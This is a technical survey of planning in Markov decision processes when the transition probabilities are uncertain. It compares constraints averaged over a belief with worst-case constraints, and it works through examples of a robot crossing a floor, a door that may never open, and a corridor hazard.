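# Average and worst-case constraints in planning under model uncertainty

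## Planning with success and safety bounds when the dynamics are unknown

Planning under model uncertainty is the problem of choosing actions when the probabilities of their results are unknown. For example, it may be unclear how well a delivery robot's wheels grip a floor, or whether a pedestrian intends to cross in front of a self-driving car. The plan usually also has to succeed often enough and cause harm rarely enough. These limits are unambiguous when there is only one model of the environment, but with several candidate models, the same plan has a different success rate in each. Someone then has to decide whether a limit applies to the average rate over the models, weighted by how credible each one is, or to the worst rate. Operations research, control theory, formal verification and reinforcement learning (the training of agents through trial and reward) all have a literature on this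 choice, often under different names.

### Markov decision processes

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) defines an MDP as a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state, a finite set of actions, a transition function $P$ and a reward function $R$. The transition function gives the probability $P(s,a,s')$ that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. This probability does not depend on how the system reached $s$. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each state; many authors use costs instead and minimise them.

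In general, a policy maps the history of states and actions to a probability for each available action. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state, and a deterministic policy assigns probability 1 to one action at each step. Fixing the policy removes every choice from the MDP and leaves a Markov chain, a process governed only by chance. Any event, such as the robot reaching the far wall, then has a definite probability.

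With one quantity to maximise and a known $P$, the problem is well understood. Value iteration, the textbook method, starts from a rough value for each state and repeats the update

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_{a}\Big\{R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,V(s')\Big\}$$

until the values settle. For many objectives the best policy is then memoryless and deterministic. Every pass of the update needs the numbers in $P$, however, and a planner that lacks them has nothing to put in the sum.

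### Bounds on success and harm

A constrained MDP optimises one quantity while keeping others within limits. The standard reference is Altman's book. Its publisher, Routledge, describes a single controller that minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others, with quantities that include delays, losses and throughput. In the 2025 paper *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models*, a business owner minimises working cost while keeping opportunity cost under a cap.

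A safety bound limits either the probability of harm or its expected cost. In *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022) assign a separate cost to each kind of unsafe behaviour and require the policy's expected total of each cost to stay below a threshold set by people. If the cost is 1 whenever the robot is in a harmful state and 0 otherwise, they interpret this as a bound on the probability of visiting harmful states. However, the total counts every visit, so its expected value can exceed the probability of at least one visit. For example, a robot that scrapes along a wall for five steps in 1% of runs has an expected cost of 0.05, but its probability of harm is 0.01. Limiting the expected number of visits is therefore stricter than limiting the probability to the same threshold.

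A satisfaction bound, by contrast, is a lower limit on how well or how often the plan achieves its task. Authors often write the task in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for statements about sequences of events, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". *Control of Probabilistic Systems under Dynamic, Partially Known Environments* (Wongpiromsarn and Frazzoli, 2012) studies a car that has to pass a pedestrian, with the task "no collision until the car reaches the last cell of the road". In LTL, "until" also requires that the car eventually reach that cell, so a car that parks forever fails the task even though it avoids a collision. Every run either satisfies an LTL task or does not, so the policy has a probability of satisfying it.

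A problem can contain several such bounds at once. Etessami and Kwiatkowska (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, ask whether a single policy can satisfy each of several LTL properties with at least its own stated probability. Raising one probability may lower another, so the answer is in general a trade-off curve with no single best point. Bounds also change the kind of policy the planner needs. Guo and Zavlanos (2017), in *Probabilistic Motion Planning under Temporal Tasks and Soft Constraints*, minimise a robot's mean cost while capping the probability that it fails its task, and they note that deterministic policies no longer suffice. Suppose the cap is 5%, and the robot has a low-cost plan that fails 8% of the time and a high-cost plan that fails 2% of the time. If it must commit to one plan, it has to use the high-cost one, but if it can choose between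 them by tossing a fair coin, it fails exactly 5% of the time at a lower mean cost. Kalagarla, Kartik and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Control of Logically Constrained Partially Observable and Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes*, extend this kind of problem to systems whose state is only partly visible to the planner, maximising reward while keeping the probability of satisfying an LTL constraint high enough.

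Guo and Zavlanos define risk as one minus the probability of success, so a single number covers both success and safety. This is too coarse for many problems. A robot that stops halfway and waits for help has failed its task without hurting anyone. In such problems, satisfaction and safety bounds restrict different events, and neither can replace the other. For example, a robot that never leaves its charger meets almost any safety bound but doesn't complete its task.

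### Chance within a model and doubt about the model

All of these bounds assume that the transition probabilities are known. Suilen and colleagues consider this assumption often prohibitive in practice, because the probabilities usually come from data and carry statistical error. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) adds that optimal policies tend to be highly sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. A small estimation error can therefore produce a plan that performs much worse than predicted.

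Badings and colleagues distinguish aleatoric uncertainty from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the process. If a car accelerates with the same force a hundred times, it reaches a slightly different speed each time because of effects too numerous and too small to track. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge. If engineers know only that the car's mass is between 950 and 1,050 kg, the mass is still a fixed number, and a better scale would determine it. An MDP with unknown transition probabilities has both kinds, because the probabilities describe aleatoric uncertainty and not knowing their values is epistemic uncertainty.

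The distinction matters for a bound because chance within a model tends to even out over many runs, whereas a mistake about the model recurs in every run until somebody notices it. The two also call for different remedies. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of learned simulators that agents use for planning, holds that epistemic uncertainty can justify gathering information or restricting operation, while aleatoric uncertainty can require robust control even after more data arrives.

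### Beliefs and plausible sets

A model here is a complete hypothesis about the dynamics, giving the probability of each next state after each action. In *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, Bordais and Raskin (2026) consider a finite list of models, which they call environments. These share their states and actions and differ only in their transition probabilities. One environment is the true one throughout the run. The planner always observes the current state but does not observe which environment it is in.

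A belief is a probability distribution over the models. Bayes' rule updates it as observations arrive: after action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$, the new weight of model $m$ is

$$b'(m)=\frac{b(m)\,P_m(s,a,s')}{\sum_{k} b(k)\,P_k(s,a,s')}.$$

Bordais and Raskin illustrate the rule with a deck in which one of two card types appears twice as often as the other, and the player has to find out which. If the player starts with belief 3/4 that card 2 is the more common one, drawing card 2 raises that belief to 6/7 and drawing card 1 lowers it to 3/5. An action whose results have the same probabilities in every model leaves the belief unchanged, so the planner learns nothing from it about which model is correct.

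The set of possible models can be infinite. When any transition probabilities are possible, the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) represents the belief by a Dirichlet distribution for each state and action, which amounts to a running count of where that action has led. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) likewise assumes that the true transition probabilities, which the agent never observes directly, are drawn from a prior. Exact updating is infeasible for large neural networks, so As and colleagues approximate the belief by fitting a distribution to the weights that the network passes through during training.

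A belief assigns weights to models, and those weights need a basis. For the car of uncertain mass, Badings and colleagues see no logical justification for assigning probabilities to values between 950 and 1,050 kg when nothing indicates which are more likely. A planner without such probabilities can still specify which models it does not rule out. These models form the plausible set, and a worst-case constraint must hold for every one of them. The set may consist of every model to which the belief gives some weight, or it may be built directly from data without a belief.

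Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020), in *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, show one way to build the set from data. For each state and action they take the estimated distribution over next states and admit every distribution within a fixed distance of it, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. With $n$ observed transitions, $S$ states and $A$ actions, the radius is

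$$\psi=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\log\frac{S A\,2^{S}}{\delta}},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the set misses the truth. Five states, two actions, 100 observations of each pair and $\delta=0.05$ give a radius of about 0.42, which allows a shift of 0.21 in probability from one outcome to another. Halving it takes 400 observations. The radius is wide because the formula has to hold for any distribution at all. Other authors avoid describing the whole set: *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws a finite number of models, tightens the safety constraint by a margin and enforces it on all of them together. With enough samples, at least one lies close to the true dynamics with high probability, and the margin covers the remaining gap.

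However the set of models is constructed, a worst-case guarantee covers the real system only if the true model is in the set or close enough to a member for such a margin to cover the gap. As and colleagues explicitly assume that the true model is in the set. A larger set makes this assumption more likely to hold but makes the constraint harder to meet. In *Multi-Objective Approaches to Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Parameters*, Scheftelowitsch and Hashemi (2017) warn that hedging against an unlikely worst case may lead to losses in other situations, so they analyse a policy's worst, best and average performance together.

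### A robot and a floor

The following invented example also appears in later sections. A robot has to cross a floor that is either dry or slippery and does not change during the crossing. The robot assigns probability 0.9 to the floor being dry and 0.1 to it being slippery, and treats both as plausible. It chooses among three policies: drive fast, drive slowly, or test the grip first and then decide how to proceed. Success means reaching the other side in time, and failure means a fall or a collision. In the remaining runs, the robot arrives late or stops short without harm.

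| Policy | Success, dry | Success, slippery | Failure, dry | Failure, slippery | Energy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Slow | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 2 |
| Test-first | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 3 |

The robot must use as little energy as possible while succeeding with probability at least 0.90 (the satisfaction bound) and failing with probability at most 0.05 (the safety bound). The probabilities in the table represent aleatoric uncertainty, while the uncertainty about the floor is epistemic. Each policy therefore has two success probabilities and two failure probabilities, and the bounds as worded do not specify how they apply to these pairs.

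Write $h_m(\pi)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ fails in model $m$, $b$ for the belief, $\mathcal{M}$ for the plausible set and $d$ for the bound. The expected constraint is

$$\sum_{m} b(m)\,h_m(\pi)\le d,$$

and the worst-case constraint, also called the robust constraint, is

$$\max_{m\in\mathcal{M}} h_m(\pi)\le d.$$

A satisfaction bound reverses the inequality and replaces the maximum with the minimum. The expected constraint limits the average over the belief but guarantees nothing about any single model. In a robust MDP, an imagined adversary picks the transition probabilities, and the worst-case constraint applies the same idea to constraints. Bordais and Raskin make the same distinction for a policy's probability of success, with their "prior" and "universal" semantics.

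A planner can use optimistic estimates for some quantities and worst-case estimates for others. As and colleagues, for example, pair an optimistic estimate of reward with safety constraints that must hold in the worst plausible model. Even when every quantity is evaluated in its worst case, the worst model may differ from one quantity to another. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) takes the minimum over the set of models separately for the reward and each constraint.

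In their example of a car and a pedestrian, Wongpiromsarn and Frazzoli gave the car one model of a pedestrian who stays on the pavement and another of a pedestrian who crosses. The highest expected probability of completing the task was 0.9454, and the highest worst-case probability, with the pedestrian free to switch between models along the way, was 0.9033. A policy could therefore meet a satisfaction bound of 0.93 in expectation but not in the worst case. The worst-case policy was slightly more aggressive than the one that maximized the expected probability, accelerating in two situations where the other did not.

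## Bounds that hold on average over a belief

To check an expected constraint, the planner works out one policy's probability of failure in each model separately and then averages these probabilities with the belief's weights. For Fast in the floor example, the average is

$$0.9\times 0.01+0.1\times 0.40=0.049.$$

The average probability of success works the same way. The bounds are at least 0.90 for success and at most 0.05 for failure.

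| Policy | Average success | Average failure | Energy cost | Meets both bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.915 | 0.049 | 1 | Yes |
| Slow | 0.800 | 0.030 | 2 | No, too little success |
| Test-first | 0.915 | 0.012 | 3 | Yes |

The robot chooses Fast, which uses a third of the energy of Test-first. Fast fails about four times as often on average, but it still meets the bound, and the problem gives no credit for failing less often than the bound allows.

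The planner has to fix the policy before averaging over the models. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) shows why, using robots that explore and must be able to return home with at least a stated probability whenever someone recalls them. In one example, two models each have probability 0.5, and a robot can move to a place from which the way back leads through U in one model and through L in the other. The robot doesn't know which model is true, so either route gets it home with probability only 0.5. A planner that picked the best return policy for each model separately would wrongly calculate a return probability of 1, because each model has a route home. A single policy can still behave differently in different models if it reacts to observations, as Test-first does.

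### What the average guarantees

If the true model is drawn at random from the belief, then by the law of total probability, the overall probability of harm equals the weighted sum in the constraint. A policy that meets the expected constraint therefore causes harm with probability at most $d$, however many models there are and however much they differ. The same argument applies to expected costs. If the robot crosses many floors, each drawn independently from the belief, about 4.9% of the crossings under Fast end in a fall or a collision. If it crosses one floor repeatedly, the rate approaches 1% or 40%, depending on the floor.

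The average also says something about individual models, though not much. Take all the models in which the policy fails with probability at least $a$. Leaving the other models out of the sum can only make it smaller, and each remaining model contributes at least $a$ times its weight, so

$$d\;\ge\;\sum_m b(m)\,h_m(\pi)\;\ge\sum_{m:\,h_m(\pi)\ge a} b(m)\,h_m(\pi)\;\ge\; a\sum_{m:\,h_m(\pi)\ge a} b(m).$$

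Dividing by $a$ shows that these models carry at most $d/a$ of the belief, which is Markov's inequality. For Fast, the average can replace $d$, so models with a failure probability of at least 0.40 carry at most $0.049/0.40=0.1225$ of the belief. The slippery floor carries 0.1. The bound is higher because the inequality leaves out the dry floor's contribution of 0.009 to the average.

For success, the inequality applies to one minus the probability of success. This quantity averages 0.085 for Fast, so the belief assigns a total probability of at most $0.085/0.40=0.2125$ to models in which Fast succeeds at most 60% of the time.

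The inequality limits the total probability that the belief assigns to dangerous models, but it doesn't limit the probability of harm within any one of them. A policy that is certain to cause harm in one model can meet a bound of 0.05 if the belief assigns that model a probability of at most 5%. The inequality also doesn't show whether the actual floor matches one of the dangerous models.

Tightening the bound is a crude remedy. To ensure through Markov's inequality that models with a failure probability of 0.40 or more carry at most 1% of the belief, the planner would have to set $d$ to 0.004. That would rule out test-first, whose average failure probability is 0.012, even though its failure probability is at most 0.03 on either floor.

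### Planning over belief states

Averaging three given policies takes a few multiplications. Searching through all possible policies is harder, because a good policy may spend time gathering information and then act on it. The standard solution is to treat the physical state $s$ and the current belief $b$ as one combined state, the belief state. After action $a$, the probability of moving to $s'$ is

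$$\sum_m b(m)\,P_m(s,a,s'),$$

and Bayes' rule then determines the new belief. These transition probabilities contain no unknown quantities, so the result is an MDP with known dynamics, which researchers call a Bayes-adaptive MDP. The formula also appears in planning with the average model, but there the belief stays fixed during planning, whereas here every observation changes it.

The Test-first row of the floor example is consistent with a test that determines with certainty whether the floor is slippery and takes enough time to lower the probability of success by 0.02. The robot begins at the starting line with belief 0.1 that the floor is slippery. After the test it is still at the starting line, but its belief is 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. It drives fast in the first case and slowly in the second, so its overall probability of failure is $0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.03=0.012$,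 as before.

Information has value in this formulation because it changes which belief state the robot reaches, and so which action it takes. The planner therefore needs no separate bonus for gathering information. With a safety bound of 0.05, the test isn't worth its energy. If the bound falls to 0.02, Fast no longer qualifies, and Test-first is the only one of the three policies that meets both bounds. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* adds that even the best policy of this kind may do worse than the best policy for a known model, because it may have to use some actions to learn, and here that loss is the 0.02.

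Lee, Jang and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Linear Programming*, write the constrained version as a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which the objective and all constraints are linear. Its unknowns are $y(s,b,a)$, the expected number of times the policy takes action $a$ in belief state $(s,b)$, with later steps weighted down by a discount factor $\gamma<1$:

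$$\max_{y\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,b,a}R(s,a)\,y(s,b,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,b,a}C(s,a)\,y(s,b,a)\le d,$$

$$\sum_{a}y(s',b',a)=\mathbb{1}[(s',b')=(s_0,b_0)]+\gamma\sum_{s,b,a}T(s',b'\mid s,b,a)\,y(s,b,a)\quad\text{for all }s',b'.$$

Here $C$ is the cost, $T$ gives the transition probabilities between belief states, and $(s_0,b_0)$ is the starting point. The last line balances visits, since the policy can be in a belief state only if it started there or arrived from another. The expected constraint is now a single linear inequality, as in a constrained MDP with a known model. Solving the program would give the exact optimum, and dividing each $y(s,b,a)$ by the total for its belief state gives the probability of each action.

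Planning over beliefs is difficult because there are so many belief states. If every state can follow every other, *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* counts $|S|^t$ reachable belief states after $t$ steps. Five physical states and 20 steps give about 95 trillion. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that for their return-home constraint it is NP-hard even to decide whether an acceptable policy exists, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. They instead impose a stricter condition that can be checked efficiently but excludes some safe policies. Full planning over belief states is still typically intractable, according to *EUBRL* (2025), a more recent paper on Bayesian exploration.

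Approximate planners work with a sample of beliefs. Kim, Kim and Poupart (2012), in *Cost-Sensitive Exploration in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, tested such a planner on a 264-state maze in which the agent knew everything except the probability of slipping. With the tighter of two cost bounds, the computation took 733 minutes. They left out a five-state problem with completely unknown dynamics because even the unconstrained version of the planner had not learned a near-optimal policy there. Lee and colleagues cut the time for the maze to 41 minutes. Their method keeps a finite set of beliefs and, when an observation leads to a belief outside the set, replaces it with a nearby belief from the set.

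These shortcuts weaken the guarantee. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that approximation error can make their policies exceed the cost bound. When Lee and colleagues ran Kim's algorithm on a problem with a cliff and a cost bound of 30, the average cost was about 55, compared with 26 for their own method. Their method was too cautious when balancing a pole on a cart, and gave up reward as a result. It predicted costs almost equal to the bounds of 50, 40 and 30, but the actual averages were about 30, 16 and 7.

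Lee and colleagues also prove a limit on the approximation error in the estimated optimal reward, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy in use meets its cost bound. The limit is proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is a million for the discount factor of 0.99 used in several of their tests. For their five-state problem with a cost bound of 50, the limit is about 297,000 times the largest gap between a belief and its nearest sampled neighbour. Total reward in that problem cannot exceed 1,000, so the limit is useful only if the gap is below about 0.003.

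### Learning under a bound averaged over the prior

Posterior sampling avoids planning over belief states. At the start of each episode (one run of fixed length), the agent draws a single model from its current belief, plans as if that model were true, follows the plan to the end of the episode and updates the belief. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* adds a cost bound $\tau$ to this scheme. The algorithm subtracts a weighted cost from the reward. The weight rises after an episode whose plan exceeds the bound in the sampled model, and falls after one whose plan stays below it. The algorithm also aims to keep the cost below $\tau$ by a margin that shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the episode number.

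The analysis relies on a symmetry between the sampled and the true model. Given what the agent has observed, both have the same distribution, so on average over the prior (the belief before any data) the agent is neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic about the best it can achieve. The total constraint violation over $K$ episodes is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\text{expected cost of episode }k-\tau\big)\Big],$$

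where the outer expectation covers the prior as well as chance. The paper proves that this total stays below a constant however large $K$ becomes, while the reward lost relative to the best permitted policy grows only as $\sqrt{K}$, up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that every model in the prior has a policy whose cost is at most some known $c_0$ below $\tau$.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the sum is signed and the constant is very large. An episode three units under the bound cancels one that exceeds it by three, and good results in one model can offset bad results in another. The constant depends on the number of early episodes in which the margin may be too wide for any policy to meet, which is $80H^3S^2A/(\tau-c_0)^2$ for episodes of length $H$. In the paper's experiment, a device streams media through a buffer with 11 possible levels and may use the faster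 of two services for at most 5 of every 10 steps on average. With $c_0=1$, the formula gives 1.21 million episodes. The experiment ran for 400,000 episodes, with the margin scaled to a twentieth of its theoretical size.

The algorithm still did well in that experiment. Its cumulative violation was negative for almost the whole run, although a few of the first policies broke the bound. But the transition probabilities were fixed rather than drawn from a prior, so the experiment shows performance in one model and doesn't test the average over models.

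Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. A sampled model may have no policy that meets the bound even when the true model has one. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (2024) handles this by assuming that some policy meets the bound in the true model by a wide margin. In *Efficient Exploration in Average-Reward Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Provodin, Kaptein and Pechenizkiy (2024) instead send the agent to the state it has visited least whenever the sampled model has no acceptable policy. After enough visits, the sampled problems become solvable with high probability. Their bound on total violation grows with the square root of the running time, so for a run 100 times as long, the bound is ten times as large in total but a tenth as large per step. For problems without constraints, *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*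 (2026) proves that the basic method achieves the best possible leading rate of reward loss under any prior, including priors in which the unknown probabilities are correlated.

All these guarantees average over the prior, so the algorithm may still learn poorly in individual models, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out. Other researchers therefore require safety in the true model. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* requires the expected cost under the true dynamics to stay within the bound in every episode. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent switches to a conservative fallback policy before its estimated cost reaches the bound. This guarantee holds with probability $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the chance that the agent's set of models does not contain the true one.

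### The case for averaging

Kim and colleagues mention two stricter options, which are to keep the actual total cost under the bound in every run or to do so with a chosen probability. They bound the expected total instead, mainly because it is easier to compute. This helps explain why expected constraints are popular with researchers, but people exposed to the harm need a better reason to accept them.

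The argument for averaging assumes that the belief captures the evidence. If one floor in ten has been slippery in the past, a planner that ignores this discards relevant information. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an online shop, where a prior can include from the start the knowledge that a customer who has put one product of a brand in the basket is likely to prefer more of that brand. The main objection is that a belief also needs weights where no evidence exists, as with the car of uncertain mass. The weights can also be distorted because researchers often simplify the calculations by assuming that what an agent learns about one state gives it no information about any other. Moldovan and Abbeel argue that safe exploration usually requires information about one state to apply to others, since a robot has to learn about dangerous places before it reaches them.

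Defenders can reply that the expected constraint works just as well with correlated beliefs, and that choosing a plausible set also requires judgement, for example about what chance of excluding the true model is acceptable. They can add that data eventually outweigh a poor prior, but that is little help to a robot that may fall on its first crossing. The premise is therefore more convincing when the weights come from records of similar cases than when someone chose them for lack of anything better.

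Averaging also assumes that a good result in one model can offset a bad result in another, even though only one model is true. If the floor is slippery and the robot fails 40% of the time, its excellent record in the dry-floor model does not reduce that risk. In work on planning with partly visible states, *Simplified Continuous High Dimensional Belief Space Planning with Adaptive Probabilistic Belief-dependent Constraints* (2023) makes a related criticism, that an expected constraint uses only the mean and ignores the rest of the distribution. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) warns that an unlikely observation can leave the planner with an extremely unsafe belief.

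The best reply is that any nonzero limit on the probability of harm already accepts this kind of offsetting. Even on a floor known to be dry, Fast fails in 1% of runs, and the other 99% don't help the person it hits. Someone who shares the robot's belief and stands in its way once faces a 4.9% chance of an accident, whether the uncertainty comes from the floor or from the wheels. The reply is less persuasive when the same unknown floor affects many crossings, because the accidents are then correlated.

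Finally, supporters of averaging hold that an unlikely model should not rule out a plan by itself. If the probability of a slippery floor were one in a million, the average failure rate of Fast would be 0.01000039, barely above its rate on a dry floor. A worst-case constraint would still reject Fast as long as the plausible set included the slippery floor. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* criticises methods that guard against modelling errors without using a belief as either very conservative or computationally infeasible. Moldovan and Abbeel likewise consider it too restrictive to require that a robot be able to recover with probability one, since most environments leave a very small chance that an unlucky sequence of events will break the system. However, their reason counts only against requiring zero risk and has little bearing on how to combine several models.

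Instead of averaging, a planner could keep a worst-case constraint and remove very unlikely models from the plausible set, but then a small difference in probability near the cut-off decides whether a model counts in full or not at all. In an average, a model's influence shrinks gradually as its probability falls.

A bound on expected cost can account for serious harms that occur only in unlikely models if people assign those harms higher costs. Suppose a fall costs 1 and a fall down a stairwell costs 1,000. If the robot is certain to fall down the stairwell in a model with weight 0.0001, that model adds 0.1 to the expected cost, which is enough to exceed a bound of 0.05. The same model would add only 0.0001 to the overall probability of harm.

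## Why the average model cannot stand in for the belief

Because planning over belief states is so expensive, it is tempting to average at an earlier point. Instead of working out a plan's result in each model and averaging the results, the planner averages the transition probabilities,

$$\bar P(s,a,s')=\sum_m b(m)\,P_m(s,a,s'),$$

and then plans as if $\bar P$ were the truth. This average model is an ordinary MDP with the same states as before, so value iteration and the linear program for constrained MDPs apply to it directly. Su and Petrik (2024), in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, call the approach the mean value problem and describe it as the simplest dynamic-programming method for a belief over several models. However, the success and failure rates it predicts can be very different from the averages over the belief.

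### A door and a hazard

Suppose a robot has to get through an automatic door. The door either opens at every try or never opens, and the robot assigns belief 0.5 to each. In the average model, the door opens with probability 0.5 at each try, whatever happened before. The probability that it opens at least once in ten tries is therefore

$$1-0.5^{10}=0.999.$$

Under the belief, the probability is $0.5\times1+0.5\times0=0.5$, and further tries don't raise it. If the satisfaction bound is 0.90, a planner that uses the average model accepts four tries, although no number of tries would meet the bound under the belief.

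The average model can also overestimate risk. Suppose a hazard in a corridor strikes either at every step or never, and the robot assigns belief 0.1 to the model in which it strikes. Over ten steps, the average model gives a probability of harm of $1-0.9^{10}=0.65$. The correct probability is 0.1, because in nine cases out of ten there is no danger. With a safety bound of 0.2, a planner using the average model would reject a plan that meets the bound.

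| Tries or steps | Door opens, average model | Door opens, belief | Hazard strikes, average model | Hazard strikes, belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.5 | 0.190 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.5 | 0.344 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.651 | 0.1 |

Averaging over the belief and using the average model give the same result for one try but different results for two, because both tries depend on the same unknown probability. Let $q$ be the probability that the door opens on any one try. Two tries succeed with probability $2q-q^2$, so the average over the belief depends on the mean of $q^2$, which is 0.5. The average model uses the square of the mean instead, which is 0.25. The difference between these two values is the variance of $q$, which measures how much $q$ differs across the models.

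The average model behaves as if the true model were drawn again at every step. It describes a building where the door is replaced before each try with a new one that works half the time. With the real door, one failure means that all later tries will fail too, and the average model loses this correlation between steps. For repeated tries of this kind, the average model never understates the probability that an event happens at least once, because that probability over $n$ tries, $1-(1-q)^n$, is concave in the per-try probability $q$. The estimate is therefore too optimistic when the event is a success and too pessimistic when it is an accident.

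The average model can instead understate harm that builds up over many steps. Suppose a robot's steering pulls it 1 cm per step, either always to the left or always to the right, with belief 0.5 for each, and there is a wall 50 cm away on either side. If the robot drives 100 steps without correcting its course, it is certain to hit a wall. In the average model, each pull is a separate coin toss, so the pulls mostly cancel out and the probability of a collision is less than one in a million. A planner therefore can't assume that the average model errs only by overstating harm.

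Information also loses its value in the average model. In the floor example, the floor would still have a one-in-ten chance of being slippery at the next step, even after a test had shown it was dry. Test-first would therefore have a downside for the planner and no benefit.

Planning over belief states avoids all these errors by applying Bayes' rule after each averaged step. Suppose the door could have any probability of opening, with all values equally likely at first. For a belief based on counts, *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* gives the probability of each next state as its count divided by the total. Starting from one count for "opens" and one for "stays shut", and assuming every earlier try has failed, the door stays shut with probability 1/2 at the first try, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on, reaching 10/11 at the tenth. The probability that it stays shut for all ten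 tries is the product of these, 1/11, or about 0.09. If the planner keeps using 1/2, it gets about 0.001, which is too low by a factor of about 93.

### Redrawing in learned simulators

Many systems that learn a simulator from data redraw the model in this way. They often train an ensemble, a group of neural networks whose disagreement indicates how uncertain the predictions are. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) reports that such systems typically pick a network at random for every prediction step. The simulated steps then follow the average of the networks' predictions. In the paper's example of a one-dimensional random walk, runs simulated this way are much more random than the real process. The paper's own method combines the networks' predictions into one estimate and stops a simulated run once too much uncertainty has accumulated.

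*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives both versions of the objective for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. In the general version, the agent draws a new model from the belief at every step. This reduces to the average over the belief if the agent keeps one model for a whole episode, or if the belief has settled on a single model. Lin and colleagues choose to optimise the general version, although they say that their algorithm also works with the average. They report better results than earlier methods on standard benchmarks. However, their objective is expected reward, and a policy can earn a high reward on a benchmark even if the objective would poorly estimate the probability of an accident.

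### When the average model is exact

The average model gives the right answer when the models share their transition probabilities and differ only in their rewards, as Grand-Clément (2026) shows in *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction Using Convex Optimization and Game Theory*. The expected total is then a linear function of the unknown rewards, so the planner can average before or after planning with the same result. The same applies to costs. If a robot's movements are known but the cost of each collision is not, the planner can safely use the average cost.

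*Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) gives two conditions under which, when transitions are unknown, the average over the belief equals the value in the average model for any given policy. The transition probabilities of different states must be independent under the belief, and no run may visit a state more than once. Both conditions hold if the robot tries each of ten doors once and whether each door works is independent of the others. The robot then gets through at least one door with probability 0.999. If all ten doors share a power supply that is either on or off, the independence condition fails and the probability is 0.5 again.

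Luis and colleagues consider the ban on repeat visits harmless, because adding the time step to the state makes every visit a visit to a new state. "At the door, try one" and "at the door, try two" are then different states, but their unknown probabilities are identical and therefore not independent. The conditions hold at the same time only if the planner treats the door as a new unknown at each try.

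How much return is lost by planning with the average model depends on the problem. Su and Petrik compared this shortcut with an algorithm that calculates a policy's value in each model separately, then weights each value by the joint probability that the model is true and that the policy has reached the current state. The weights matter because being in a state can be evidence about which model is true. In a pest-control problem with 51 states, planned with 100 models and tested on 100 others, the average model led to a mean return of −2,147, while the algorithm achieved −1,067. A planner that knew the true model would have reached −882. Most of the improvement came from the weights, since a method that evaluated the models separately but kept the initial belief throughout scored −1,915.

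In the inventory and HIV-treatment problems, by contrast, the average model did just as well as the better algorithm. It was also faster, taking 0.36 minutes on the pest-control problem instead of 5.39. These experiments measured average return without any constraint, so they don't show how often plans made in the average model would have broken a safety bound.

Grand-Clément notes that finding the best policy for the belief is NP-hard even with only two models of equal weight, so no known efficient method always finds it. Planning with the average model is attractive because it avoids this difficulty, but it solves a different problem.

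### The ability to return home

Moldovan and Abbeel deal with the error directly in their work on safe exploration. Many exploration algorithms assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that any state can eventually be reached from any other, so a robot can recover from every mistake. Real machines often can't. Moldovan and Abbeel give the example of a helicopter that is learning to fly and cannot recover on its own after a crash.

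They therefore define safety as the ability to get home. The robot follows an exploration policy $\pi_o$ until someone recalls it at a random time $T$, and then switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. Let $S_T$ be its state at that moment, and let $H_m(s,\pi_r)$ be the probability that the return policy ever reaches home from state $s$ in model $m$. The exploration policy is safe at level $\ell$ if some return policy satisfies

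$$\sum_m b(m)\;\mathbb{E}_m^{\pi_o}\big[H_m(S_T,\pi_r)\big]\;\ge\;\ell.$$

This is an expected constraint on a pair of policies.

Moldovan and Abbeel consider three simpler definitions of safety and reject each with a counterexample. One definition lists the safe states and actions and forbids all others. It fails because safety is a property of whole policies, since whether an action is safe can depend on what the robot does afterwards and how often it visits a state. In their example, the same state and action occur both in a policy that is safe at level 0.8 and in one that is certain to end in a dead end.

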